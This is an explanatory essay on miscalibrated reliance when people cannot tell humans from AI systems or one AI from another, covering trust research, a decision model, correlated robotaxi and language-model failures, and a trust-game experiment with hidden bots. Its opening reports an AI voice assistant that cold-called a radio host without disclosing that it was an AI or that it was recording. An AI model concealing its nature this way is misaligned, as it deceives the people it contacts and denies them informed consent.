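# Miscalibrated reliance when people cannot tell AI from human counterparts

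## Trust, reliance and reliability when people and AI systems mix

Miscalibrated reliance means depending on another party more, or less, than that party's actual performance justifies. People have always made this error about each other, and they make it about machines too. A newer form occurs when humans and AI systems fill the same roles and the people dealing with them cannot tell which is which. An ordinary sales call can create most of the conditions for it. The ADM+S Centre described one such call in *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). An AI voice assistant calling itself Daniel phoned an ABC Radio host in Brisbane shortly before a live broadcast and tried to start a conversation about property sales. The host took several minutes to realise that the caller was an AI. She said that nothing at the start of the call told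 her this or that the system was recording her.

Daniel was the host's counterpart, the party whose behaviour she had to predict. A counterpart's type is whether it is a human, an AI, or one particular AI system. Over a month the host presumably hears from both people and machines, so her callers are a mixed population. For those first minutes she faced hidden identity, because she could not tell which type was on the line.

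Suppose Daniel offers to send a valuer to a woman's house. Her trust is how far she expects the offer to be kept. Her reliance is what she does because of it, such as leaving work early to meet the valuer, which turns out well only if a valuer appears. Daniel's reliability is the probability that a valuer comes when Daniel has promised one. Reliability may be high for that promise and low for a question about local planning rules, so a reliability figure means little without a specified task and setting.

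### Trust and reliance come apart

The distinction between attitude and behaviour comes from psychology. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they place trust in a sequence where beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

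Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a setting where trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human source and one from an AI system. The researchers had planted common misconceptions in some of the explanations. The first pairs had no source labels. In the two later phases, each student saw true labels in one and swapped labels in the other, in either order. Throughout, the students rated their confidence and explained their reasoning aloud.

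The students thought more highly of human experts than of AI but used them less. Teaching assistants knew the material and where students struggle, but asking one meant risking embarrassment. One student said, "I don't want to bother them." The students described AI as shallow, prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but used it anyway because it was private and always available. Eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, and the researchers relied on students' accounts of their habits rather than observing them study. Still, it is plausible that judgements of competence shaped the students' trust, while convenience and fear of looking stupid shaped their reliance. If so, a more accurate AI might gain their trust without changing how much they rely on it.

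Statistical studies suggest that trust and reliance are positively but loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for only about 18 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Participants with less trust were also more likely to look at the underlying evidence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) broke trust into several dimensions and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly. With every version of the AI, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched a decision from approval to rejection after talking with it.

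A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people do. For example, a survey showing that people distrust driverless cars does little to predict who will step out in front of one.

### Where the idea of calibration comes from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who still have to work around it.

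Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault and misfires on 1 per cent of healthy checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, a thousand checks will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the real fault.

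Lee and See treat these errors as failures of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Their examples of too much trust include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For too little trust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates better automation from worse. Someone whose trust rises only from six to seven out of ten when a system goes from failing half the time to almost never failing has poor resolution. Trust has specificity, their third term, when it attaches to the right function at the right moment rather than to the whole system.

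Suspicious people are not necessarily better calibrated. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they see.

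Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour rather than attitude, and means that a person relies more on a counterpart that is more reliable. Over-reliance is relying on a counterpart whose reliability is too low to justify it, and under-reliance is declining to rely on one whose reliability is high enough. How reliable the counterpart needs to be depends on the stakes. A 90 per cent chance that the valuer will turn up is enough to justify tidying the living room, but the same chance that an approaching car will stop does not justify stepping off the kerb.

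In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and found that measures of reliance were still fragmented. They favour a strict definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference in each case. Accepting a wrong answer is then over-reliance, however accurate the system usually is. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 times in 100 does well at the task but does not meet this definition, because they are complying without judging the advice.

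This makes sense for a doctor who has the scan on the desk and time to look at it. It works poorly for a pedestrian, who sees a car coming closer, has no answer to check, and must act on the odds. In brief encounters with strangers, it is fairer to judge reliance by the odds, and one bad outcome then does not prove that the person relied too much.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output of an automated system. This wording is close to the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of this tendency in themselves. The definition presupposes that they know an automated system is involved.

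### Why the older research does not settle the matter

Nearly all of this work shares the assumption that people know what they are relying on. The A320's pilots knew that an autopilot was flying, and which one. A later review with the same main title as Lee and See's, *Trust in automation*, covered 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and included only experiments in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal. Even experiments that compared a human with a machine tended to tell participants which was which. Pearson (2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice about the safest route for a military convoy, some of it from an automated tool and some from a human. Trust in the automation fell as workload rose, and trust in the human increased as perceived risk rose. Participants who didn't know which advice came from which source would have had no basis for trusting the two differently.

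*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on AI teammates has told participants which teammates were AI. Its own 786 participants were not told, and they distinguished AI teammates from human ones no better than chance.

Lee and See say that trust in automation rests on its performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present job is one they had in mind). The radio host could observe a little of Daniel's performance. But without a label telling her whether Daniel was a person or a machine, she couldn't judge process or purpose, since a human agent on commission and a voice system working through a list of numbers differ on both. Lee and See report that trust resting on a single basis tends to be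 volatile. They also report that general expectations about others dominate when a situation is ambiguous and fade as a relationship develops. A cold call or a meeting at a junction ends before any relationship can develop, so trust there depends mostly on general expectations.

"Use" in Parasuraman and Riley's sense is voluntary, and an operator who loses faith in a machine can turn it off. People in a mixed population cannot turn off the other driver or the other side's negotiator. They can hang up on a caller, but they can't ensure that the next one is human. They can still choose how much to rely on the counterpart in front of them. The older concepts of calibration and specificity apply to that choice, but the older findings about how people reach good calibration may not, because they come from users who spent hours with one known machine.

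### Human or AI, and which AI

Identity can be hidden at two levels. At the more familiar level, as in the Brisbane call, a person cannot tell whether the counterpart is human or AI. People also make the opposite mistake of taking a human for an AI. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* describes a human agent whose customers have shouted at her and hung up because they thought she was a machine.

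At the other level, the person knows that the counterpart is an AI but cannot tell which one. This happened to ChatGPT users in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 inside ChatGPT was a system of models, with an unseen router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who complained that a user asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. GPT-5 topped the ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis at its highest reasoning setting, but came below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. "GPT-5" therefore had no single level of reliability for users to learn.

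OpenAI told the public that a router existed, but some resellers of AI access conceal that they have swapped one model for another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements by Zhang and colleagues in which about 45.8 per cent of the access points they examined at unofficial resellers failed a model identity check. One, sold as GPT-5, had the behavioural fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

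Software does not reliably catch such swaps either. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested classifiers, programs that recognise a model by the style of its replies, on conversations where one model took over from another partway through. When Anthropic's Haiku stood in for the larger Sonnet, the classifier flagged 87 per cent of Haiku's replies in conversations Haiku had conducted from the start, but only 54 per cent in those Sonnet had begun. Training on examples of such handovers raised the latter figure to just 62 per cent. The loss varied considerably with the pairing and was slight for some models. A customer reading the replies has far less information than the classifier did.

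Both kinds of hidden identity do the most harm while the mix of humans and machines is changing. When almost all callers are of one kind, human or machine, people who assume they are dealing with that kind are seldom wrong. When the mix is more even, any single assumption is often wrong. Roads are in or approaching this middle stage. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe automated vehicles as gradually joining networks that human drivers dominate.

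Capabilities change at the same time, so what a person learns about a counterpart can be accurate at first and wrong a few months later. GPT-5's router broke down for part of a day in its first week, and OpenAI's chief executive, quoted by Willison, conceded that the model "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, who then got the fast, cheap GPT-5.2 Instant by default, The Decoder reported. Anyone on those plans who had learned to rely on the router to send hard questions to a stronger model could no longer do so.

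From the outside, a counterpart that has got worse looks the same as one that has been replaced by something worse. Lee and See want trust to follow changes in capability from moment to moment, which a person can do only by knowing which of these has happened. Some of the confusion over whether a counterpart is human or AI may fade with time, if one or the other comes to fill a given role almost entirely. Time will help less with working out which AI it is, as long as developers keep releasing new systems under old names.

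## What it costs not to know who you are dealing with

A person who doesn't know whether she is dealing with an AI or a human is worse off only if she would have acted differently had she known. A small decision model lets us work out when that happens and how much is at stake. The model's numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured from real callers or cars.

### When relying pays

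The woman from the earlier example, whose caller promised that a valuer would come, has to decide whether to leave work early. If she leaves early and the valuer comes, she gains b. If nobody comes, she loses c. If she stays at work, she neither gains nor loses. When the caller's reliability is r, leaving early is worth r·b − (1 − r)·c on average, which is positive when r exceeds c/(b + c). If b is 1 and c is 4, so that her loss from a wasted afternoon is four times her gain from a kept appointment, the threshold is 0.80.

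The sociologist Coleman arrived at the same rule in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* by treating trust as a bet. A person should place trust when the chance of winning, divided by the chance of losing, exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without cash. The bank's manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. Coleman doesn't say how much Hambros hoped to earn, but if it was £2,000 in future business, the manager needed to be more than 99 per cent sure of repayment, and he could be that sure partly because he knew who was calling.

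The rule assumes people care only about the average result. Someone who dreads a loss more than its size warrants will want higher reliability before relying on a counterpart.

### What knowing the type is worth

Suppose AI callers keep 95 per cent of their promises to send a valuer and human callers keep 75 per cent. If a share q of callers are AI, the pooled (average) reliability is q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × 0.75, which reaches 0.80 when q is 0.25. If relying on a caller is worthwhile only above 80 per cent reliability, someone who cannot tell the callers apart should rely on all of them when more than a quarter are AI, and on none when fewer are.

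Each policy is miscalibrated even though it is the best she can do with what she knows. She under-relies on the AI callers below a quarter and over-relies on the human ones above it, and she can make these errors without being biased or careless.

If she knew each caller's type, she would rely only on the AI callers. Relying on an AI caller is worth 0.75 on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4), and relying on a human caller is worth −0.25. Knowing the type is therefore worth 0.75q per call below the switching point, where she now misses the gain from AI callers, and 0.25(1 − q) per call above it, where she now takes the loss from human callers.

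| AI share (q) | Pooled reliability | Average payoff, type hidden | Average payoff, type visible | Value of knowing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The value of knowing who you are dealing with is zero when only one type exists, and it peaks at 0.1875 when pooled reliability equals the threshold. Hidden identity is therefore mainly a problem during the transition from one type to the other.

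The stakes determine when in the transition knowing the type is most valuable. If the loss from a wasted afternoon were 9 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.90, and the value of knowing the type would peak at 0.375, twice the earlier peak, when the AI share reached 0.75. If the loss were only 2, the threshold would be 0.67 and she could rely on everyone. The type matters only when the threshold falls between the two reliabilities, so remedies that narrow the gap in reliability can help even if nobody learns to tell the types apart.

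*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to doubt that the right general level of trust is enough for people to do well. It studies people who receive advice from an AI and splits the payoff they lose into two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

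The same split applies to the calls. Suppose half the callers are AI, and the woman, having read that half of all callers are unreliable, relies on every other call whoever is speaking. She earns 0.125 per call, compared with 0.25 if she relied on everyone and 0.375 if she could see types. She relies exactly as often as she would if she could see types, so all of her loss is discrimination loss. Telling the public to be "more sceptical of callers" could easily produce this result.

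Guo and colleagues also insist that errors be measured by lost payoff, because errors near the threshold lose little. With the original stakes, relying on a counterpart whose reliability is 0.79 loses 0.05 on average. At a reliability of 0.50, the average loss is 1.50, thirty times as much, though each would be one case of over-reliance in a simple count.

### When guessing helps

People who get no label usually guess. Suppose the woman can identify a caller's type from the voice 70 per cent of the time, whichever type is calling, and that half the callers are AI. When she guesses "AI", the caller's reliability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.89. When she guesses "human", it is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.81. Both figures are above 0.80, so she should leave work early either way, and her guess doesn't improve her decision even though it is much better than chance.

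The guess matters only if "human" lowers reliability below 0.80, which at this mix requires an accuracy above 75 per cent. Above that, the value grows slowly. A guess that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.025 per call, a fifth of the value of certainty, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.075.

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability in medicine, describes a patient whose chest pain is typical of angina, which means a 90 per cent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98 per cent, and a normal one lowers it to 76 per cent. Most physicians would begin treatment well below 76 per cent, so neither result changes what they do. The primer recommends ordering a test only when the result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer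 turned this into a formal rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which says a doctor should neither test nor treat below one probability and should treat without testing above a second, higher one.

A guess about whether a caller is AI has a similar useful range. If the guess is right 70 per cent of the time, it helps only when AI makes up between 12.5 and about 44 per cent of callers. It helps most at 25 per cent, where pooled reliability equals the threshold and any guess better than chance is useful. When 80 per cent of callers are AI, acting on a suspicion that the caller is human helps the woman only if her guesses are right more than 92 per cent of the time.

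In Coleman's slightly different account, people deciding whether to trust seek information to move their estimate as far as possible from the critical point, in either direction, so that they can be certain of their decision. Information that moves the estimate further from that point on the same side doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't change the payoff either, though the search may well feel the way he describes.

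A fair objection to the 70 per cent calculation is that it treats every guess as equally good, when some callers are easier to identify than others. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026), which models populations that mix people and AI agents, allows for this by giving each member its own probability of being human, which a classifier could supply. Suppose the woman can identify 40 per cent of callers with certainty and guesses at the other 60 per cent, getting half of them right. Her overall accuracy is still 70 per cent, but she can now gain 0.05 per call instead of nothing by acting on the certain cases and treating the rest as average, provided she knows which of her guesses are reliable.

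### Trust that lags behind the mix

So far the woman has known what share of her counterparts are AI and how reliable AI and human counterparts each are. In practice she would have to learn this from experience, while the mix kept changing.

In the reverse case, humans keep 95 per cent of their promises and AI callers keep 70 per cent. At first every caller is human, and then the AI share rises by one percentage point with each call. Pooled reliability falls from 0.95 and reaches the 0.80 threshold when the AI share is 0.60. At that point she should stop relying on anyone she cannot identify. She cannot see the share or the pooled figure, so she has only her own trust to go by. It starts at 0.95, and after each call she moves it 5 per cent of the way toward the outcome of that call.

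On average, her trust eventually exceeds pooled reliability by almost 0.05. Pooled reliability drops by only 0.0025 per call, so this gap puts her about 20 calls behind. She stops relying when the AI share is near 0.80. Over those 20 calls she loses about 2.4 units, roughly a tenth of what she gained from the first 60.

The lag in calls depends on how fast she learns (1 divided by 5 per cent is 20 calls), and the harm depends on how far the mix moves during those calls. If the AI share rose by one percentage point every ten calls, she would stop only about two points late. The people most exposed are those who rarely meet such counterparts while the mix is changing quickly, such as someone who sells a house once a decade.

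If she learned faster, correcting her trust by 20 per cent of each surprise, the average lag would shrink to about five points. But a single missed appointment would take her trust from 0.95 to 0.76, and she would stop relying on callers who were nearly all reliable humans. At 5 per cent, the same missed appointment lowers her trust only to about 0.90. These figures also describe her average path. In any one person's history, a run of bad luck could end reliance long before the AI share reached 0.60, and good luck could extend it past 0.80.

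With labels, she would still have to learn how far to trust AI callers, but she could keep relying on the human callers while she did. Suppose she could see whether each caller was human or AI and kept a separate tally for each type, starting her trust in AI callers at the same 0.95. That trust would fall below the threshold after about 18 AI calls, which on this schedule is roughly the 60th call overall. Experiments on learning under hidden identity can test how closely real people follow a rule like this.

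The lag can be worse when AI callers are the better type, as in the earlier numbers. She starts by relying on nobody and should begin relying on callers once the AI share passes 0.25. If she can watch how other people's appointments turn out, the same 5 per cent rule has her begin at a share of about 0.43. If she can learn whether a caller keeps promises only by relying on one, she never begins, because she gets no evidence while she relies on nobody. Under-reliance may therefore go uncorrected, whereas over-reliance produces failures that eventually correct it.

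### Copies of one AI fail together

Pooled reliability is an average that assumes encounters are independent. This is roughly true of human counterparts. If one estate agent forgets an appointment, you can infer little about whether the next one will. But copies of an AI run the same software, so a situation that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too.

Waymo's driverless taxis have had several failures of this kind. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a backwards-facing pickup that was being towed at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Someone who saw the first collision and assumed only that car was faulty would have had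 no reason to worry about the second car.

The pattern recurred on a larger scale in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists five events on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report estimates that all 3,871 recalled driving systems had the defect.

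Shared software also lets a company repair all its cars with the same update, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo began updating the affected cars on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. But Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported a further recall in November, after California had barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. Pedestrians and other drivers can't see when the cars are updated, so after an update that improves the cars' driving, their past experience leaves them too pessimistic.

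Two AI systems with the same average reliability can give people very different evidence of how reliable they are. Suppose each has a reliability of 0.95, and a person meets one of them ten times a day. The first fails at random in one encounter in 20. The second works perfectly on most days, but on one day in 20, also at random, every copy fails. After two weeks, or 140 encounters, fewer than one in a thousand people who met the first system would have seen no failures, compared with almost half of those who met the second. That half could reasonably believe that the second system never fails.

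Statisticians account for correlation between observations by calculating how many independent observations they are equivalent to. If the correlation between any two encounters is as low as 0.1, 100 encounters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and additional encounters can never raise that number above ten. A person who has dealt with a particular AI hundreds of times may therefore feel that she knows it well but still have little idea how it behaves in conditions that have not yet come up.

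Joint failures can also do more harm than the same number of separate ones. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing one, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. In the model, c rises with the number of counterparts that fail at the same time, and so does the reliability needed to justify relying on them.

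Dealing with several different language models spreads the risk of error less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies, and accurate models are the ones people most want to use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

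Not all of this agreement is evidence of a shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two unconnected models will both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so whether they agree too much depends on the baseline. The forecasting result is particularly open to this objection, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently. Kim and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to it because it compares which wrong answer each model picked, although unconnected models could still pick the same one because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

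For applicants, the effect of the agreement may matter more than its source. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant who takes 20 rejections as 20 separate opinions overestimates how many independent judgements were made.

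Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the idea and showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

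### Reliable actors go unrewarded

The model also treats the reliability of each type as fixed. In a market, firms choose how much to spend on reliability, and they have less reason to spend anything when people cannot tell which type they are dealing with.

The argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers know only the average quality and will pay only an average price. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. At a price of 0.75, owners of the better cars among these withdraw them too, the average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will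 pay only about 0.56. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than the price, so none sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof wrote that the returns for good quality go "mainly to the entire group", and something similar happens to callers who cannot be identified. Suppose a firm that makes 2 per cent of all calls spends money to raise its reliability from 0.75 to 0.95. Average reliability across all calls rises by only 0.004. The people it phones don't notice the change and treat its calls like anyone else's, so the firm pays for the whole improvement but shares the benefit with its competitors. A firm that saves money by being less reliable shares the harm with them in the same way.

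Once pooled reliability falls below the threshold, reliable actors lose directly. In the lag example, people eventually stop relying on any callers, including the humans who keep 95 per cent of their promises. Some of those humans will leave the business, which raises the AI share and lowers pooled reliability again. The call-centre agent whose customers hung up because they took her for a machine was already bearing part of this loss. Akerlof makes the same point about dishonest traders, whose harm includes the honest trade they drive out as well as what they take from the people they cheat.

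The comparison is weaker outside markets. Careful drivers don't give up their cars when pedestrians become wary, so traffic won't collapse the way a market can. Akerlof's sellers also know the quality of what they sell, whereas a firm that has just installed an AI agent may not know how often it fails.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less next time. This works only if they can tell whose product they had and if the name keeps referring to the same thing. GPT-5's unseen router is a reason to doubt the second condition. A guarantee requires the customer to know less. If the valuer's firm paid the woman 3 of the 4 units she loses when nobody turns up, her own loss would be 1 and her threshold would fall to 0.50, low enough for her to rely on every caller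 in either example. She would need to know which firm to claim from, but not whether a person or a machine had phoned her.

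## How experience with one actor is credited to another

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples leaves work early and the valuer never comes. She will expect less of some future callers. If the caller was an AI she took for a person, she may lower her opinion of people. This is misattribution, crediting one type's behaviour to another because the caller's identity is hidden. If she knew the caller was an AI and now expects every AI caller to break its promises, she is overgeneralising, which means judging all members of a known type by one of them.

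An "AI" label should reduce misattribution, but it may encourage overgeneralisation because it puts systems that have little in common under the same name.

### A trust game with hidden bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested misattribution in three experiments with 975 people from the UK and the US, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. Each round of their game had three players, a selector and two candidates. The selector began with 10 points and could keep them or give them all to one candidate. The experimenters tripled any points she gave, so the chosen candidate held 30 and could return any number of them. Before deciding, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their replies. She also stated how many points she expected each to return. Both candidates committed to a return before they knew whom she had chosen,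 so the researchers could see how many points the rejected candidate would have returned.

Relying on a candidate costs the selector 10 points, so it pays only when the candidate returns more than 10.

Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The researchers gave each bot a persona and the rules of the game, but no advice on strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. Everyone was anonymous, and the same three players never met twice. A selector could therefore learn how candidates generally behaved but could not build a history with any one of them.

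In the first experiment, the researchers did not tell participants that some candidates might be bots. They analysed each person's first nine rounds.

| Candidates | Points returned | Points selectors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in human-only groups | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Humans in mixed groups, identity hidden | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Bots in mixed groups, identity hidden | 19.1 | 13.7 |

Selectors in the human-only groups had roughly the right expectations. Those in the mixed groups expected almost the same return from humans and bots, although the bots returned nearly 8 points more. They chose humans in 45 per cent of rounds and bots in 41 per cent. They made the best available choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent in the human-only groups.

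Selectors in the mixed groups earned more than those in the human-only groups, because even when they chose carelessly, they often got a generous bot. They could have earned even more by telling bots and humans apart.

Selectors could have used reply length as a clue, since the bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen the more generous candidate in 75.5 per cent of rounds, but real selectors did so in 63.2 per cent even in the second half of the game. At the end, 83 per cent of participants in mixed groups believed that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55 per cent of those in groups without bots.

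Selectors had wrong expectations of the candidates, but a dislike of bots does not explain their choices. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a 2025 conference paper on the first two experiments, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report that a candidate's type made no difference to selectors' choices once the analysis accounted for what selectors expected from each candidate.

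In the first round of the conference paper's mixed groups, selectors expected 11.8 points from humans and would have got 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7 and would have got 9.7. Their expectations had gone from about 1 point too low to 4 points too high. Only 1.9 points of this 5-point swing came from rising expectations, and the other 3.1 came from humans giving less. Misattribution accounts for the rise in expectations, and it may also explain why selectors failed to notice that humans were giving less, since the bots' generosity would have masked it. By the end, relying on a human lost money on average, although selectors expected it to make money.

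Because of this mistake, selectors chose the human candidates about as often as they did in groups without bots, so the bots got little reward for being more reliable. This is roughly what one would expect from Akerlof's argument about used cars.

### How a belief leaks from one type to another

To explain these results, Jiang and colleagues adapted a standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule. For a single type of counterpart, it is the rule that governed the woman's trust in the previous section:

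new belief = old belief + learning rate × (actual return − old belief)

The difference in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate is the fraction of it that is added to the belief. With two types of actor, an outcome changes the belief about the type that produced it at one learning rate and can change the belief about the other type at a second rate. The second rate measures how much experience with one type is credited to the other.

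Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everyone. Her own-type rate is 0.3 and her leak is 0.2. She chooses a bot, which returns 19 points, so the surprise is 7. The number of points she expects from bots rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, to 14.1. The number she expects from humans also rises, by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, to 13.4, although no human has returned any points.

In the next round she chooses a human, who returns 11.4. She expected 13.4, so the surprise is −2. Her belief about humans falls by 0.6 to 12.8, and her belief about bots falls by 0.4 to 13.7. After two rounds, she expects only 0.9 points more from bots than from humans. With no leak, the gap would be about 2.3. (The figures 12.8 and 13.7 match the averages in the table, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that real selectors learned at these rates.)

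When identity is hidden, the selector's belief about bots is what she expects after reading a message that, unknown to her, a bot wrote. She has no opinion about bots that she could put into words. The researchers, who knew whether a bot or a human wrote each message, sorted her answers afterwards.

If the selector keeps choosing each type half the time, the leak speeds up her learning about the overall level of returns but slows her learning about the difference between the types. On average, her error about the overall level shrinks by 25 per cent per round (half of 0.3 + 0.2), while her error about the difference shrinks by only 5 per cent (half of 0.3 − 0.2). After nine rounds, she would expect 2.8 points more from bots, compared with 5.9 without the leak and a true difference of 7.7. She can still learn the difference as long as the leak is smaller than the own-type rate. If the two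 are equal, both beliefs always move together and she never learns it.

Selectors in the hidden games were close to this last case. A simpler model with one belief about all candidates predicted their expectations as well as the model with separate beliefs. When Jiang and colleagues labelled the candidates in later experiments, the model with separate beliefs predicted expectations better, and the effect of experience with humans on expectations about bots fell almost to zero.

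Pooling does not fully explain the selectors' expectations. Someone who pooled bots and humans perfectly would have expected about 15 points from everyone, the average return across both, but the selectors expected about 13. They may have started with low expectations and learned slowly, or they may have been reluctant to believe generous offers from strangers.

### What labels changed

In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that some candidates could be bots. In half the groups, an icon also showed which candidates were bots. During the first two rounds with icons, selectors chose bots 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent. They did not expect less from the bots, so the labels revealed a preference for humans that was unrelated to expected returns.

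Selectors initially preferred humans, but experience reversed this preference. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent. By the final round, according to the conference paper, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Over the whole game, selectors with labels earned 2.7 points a round less than the best possible payoff, while selectors without labels earned 3.9 less.

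The human candidates returned less as the game went on, even though they were competing with visibly generous bots. They took more from each selector who still chose them. No human candidate could build a personal reputation, so each had a reason to keep the points and leave the others to improve the reputation of humans in general.

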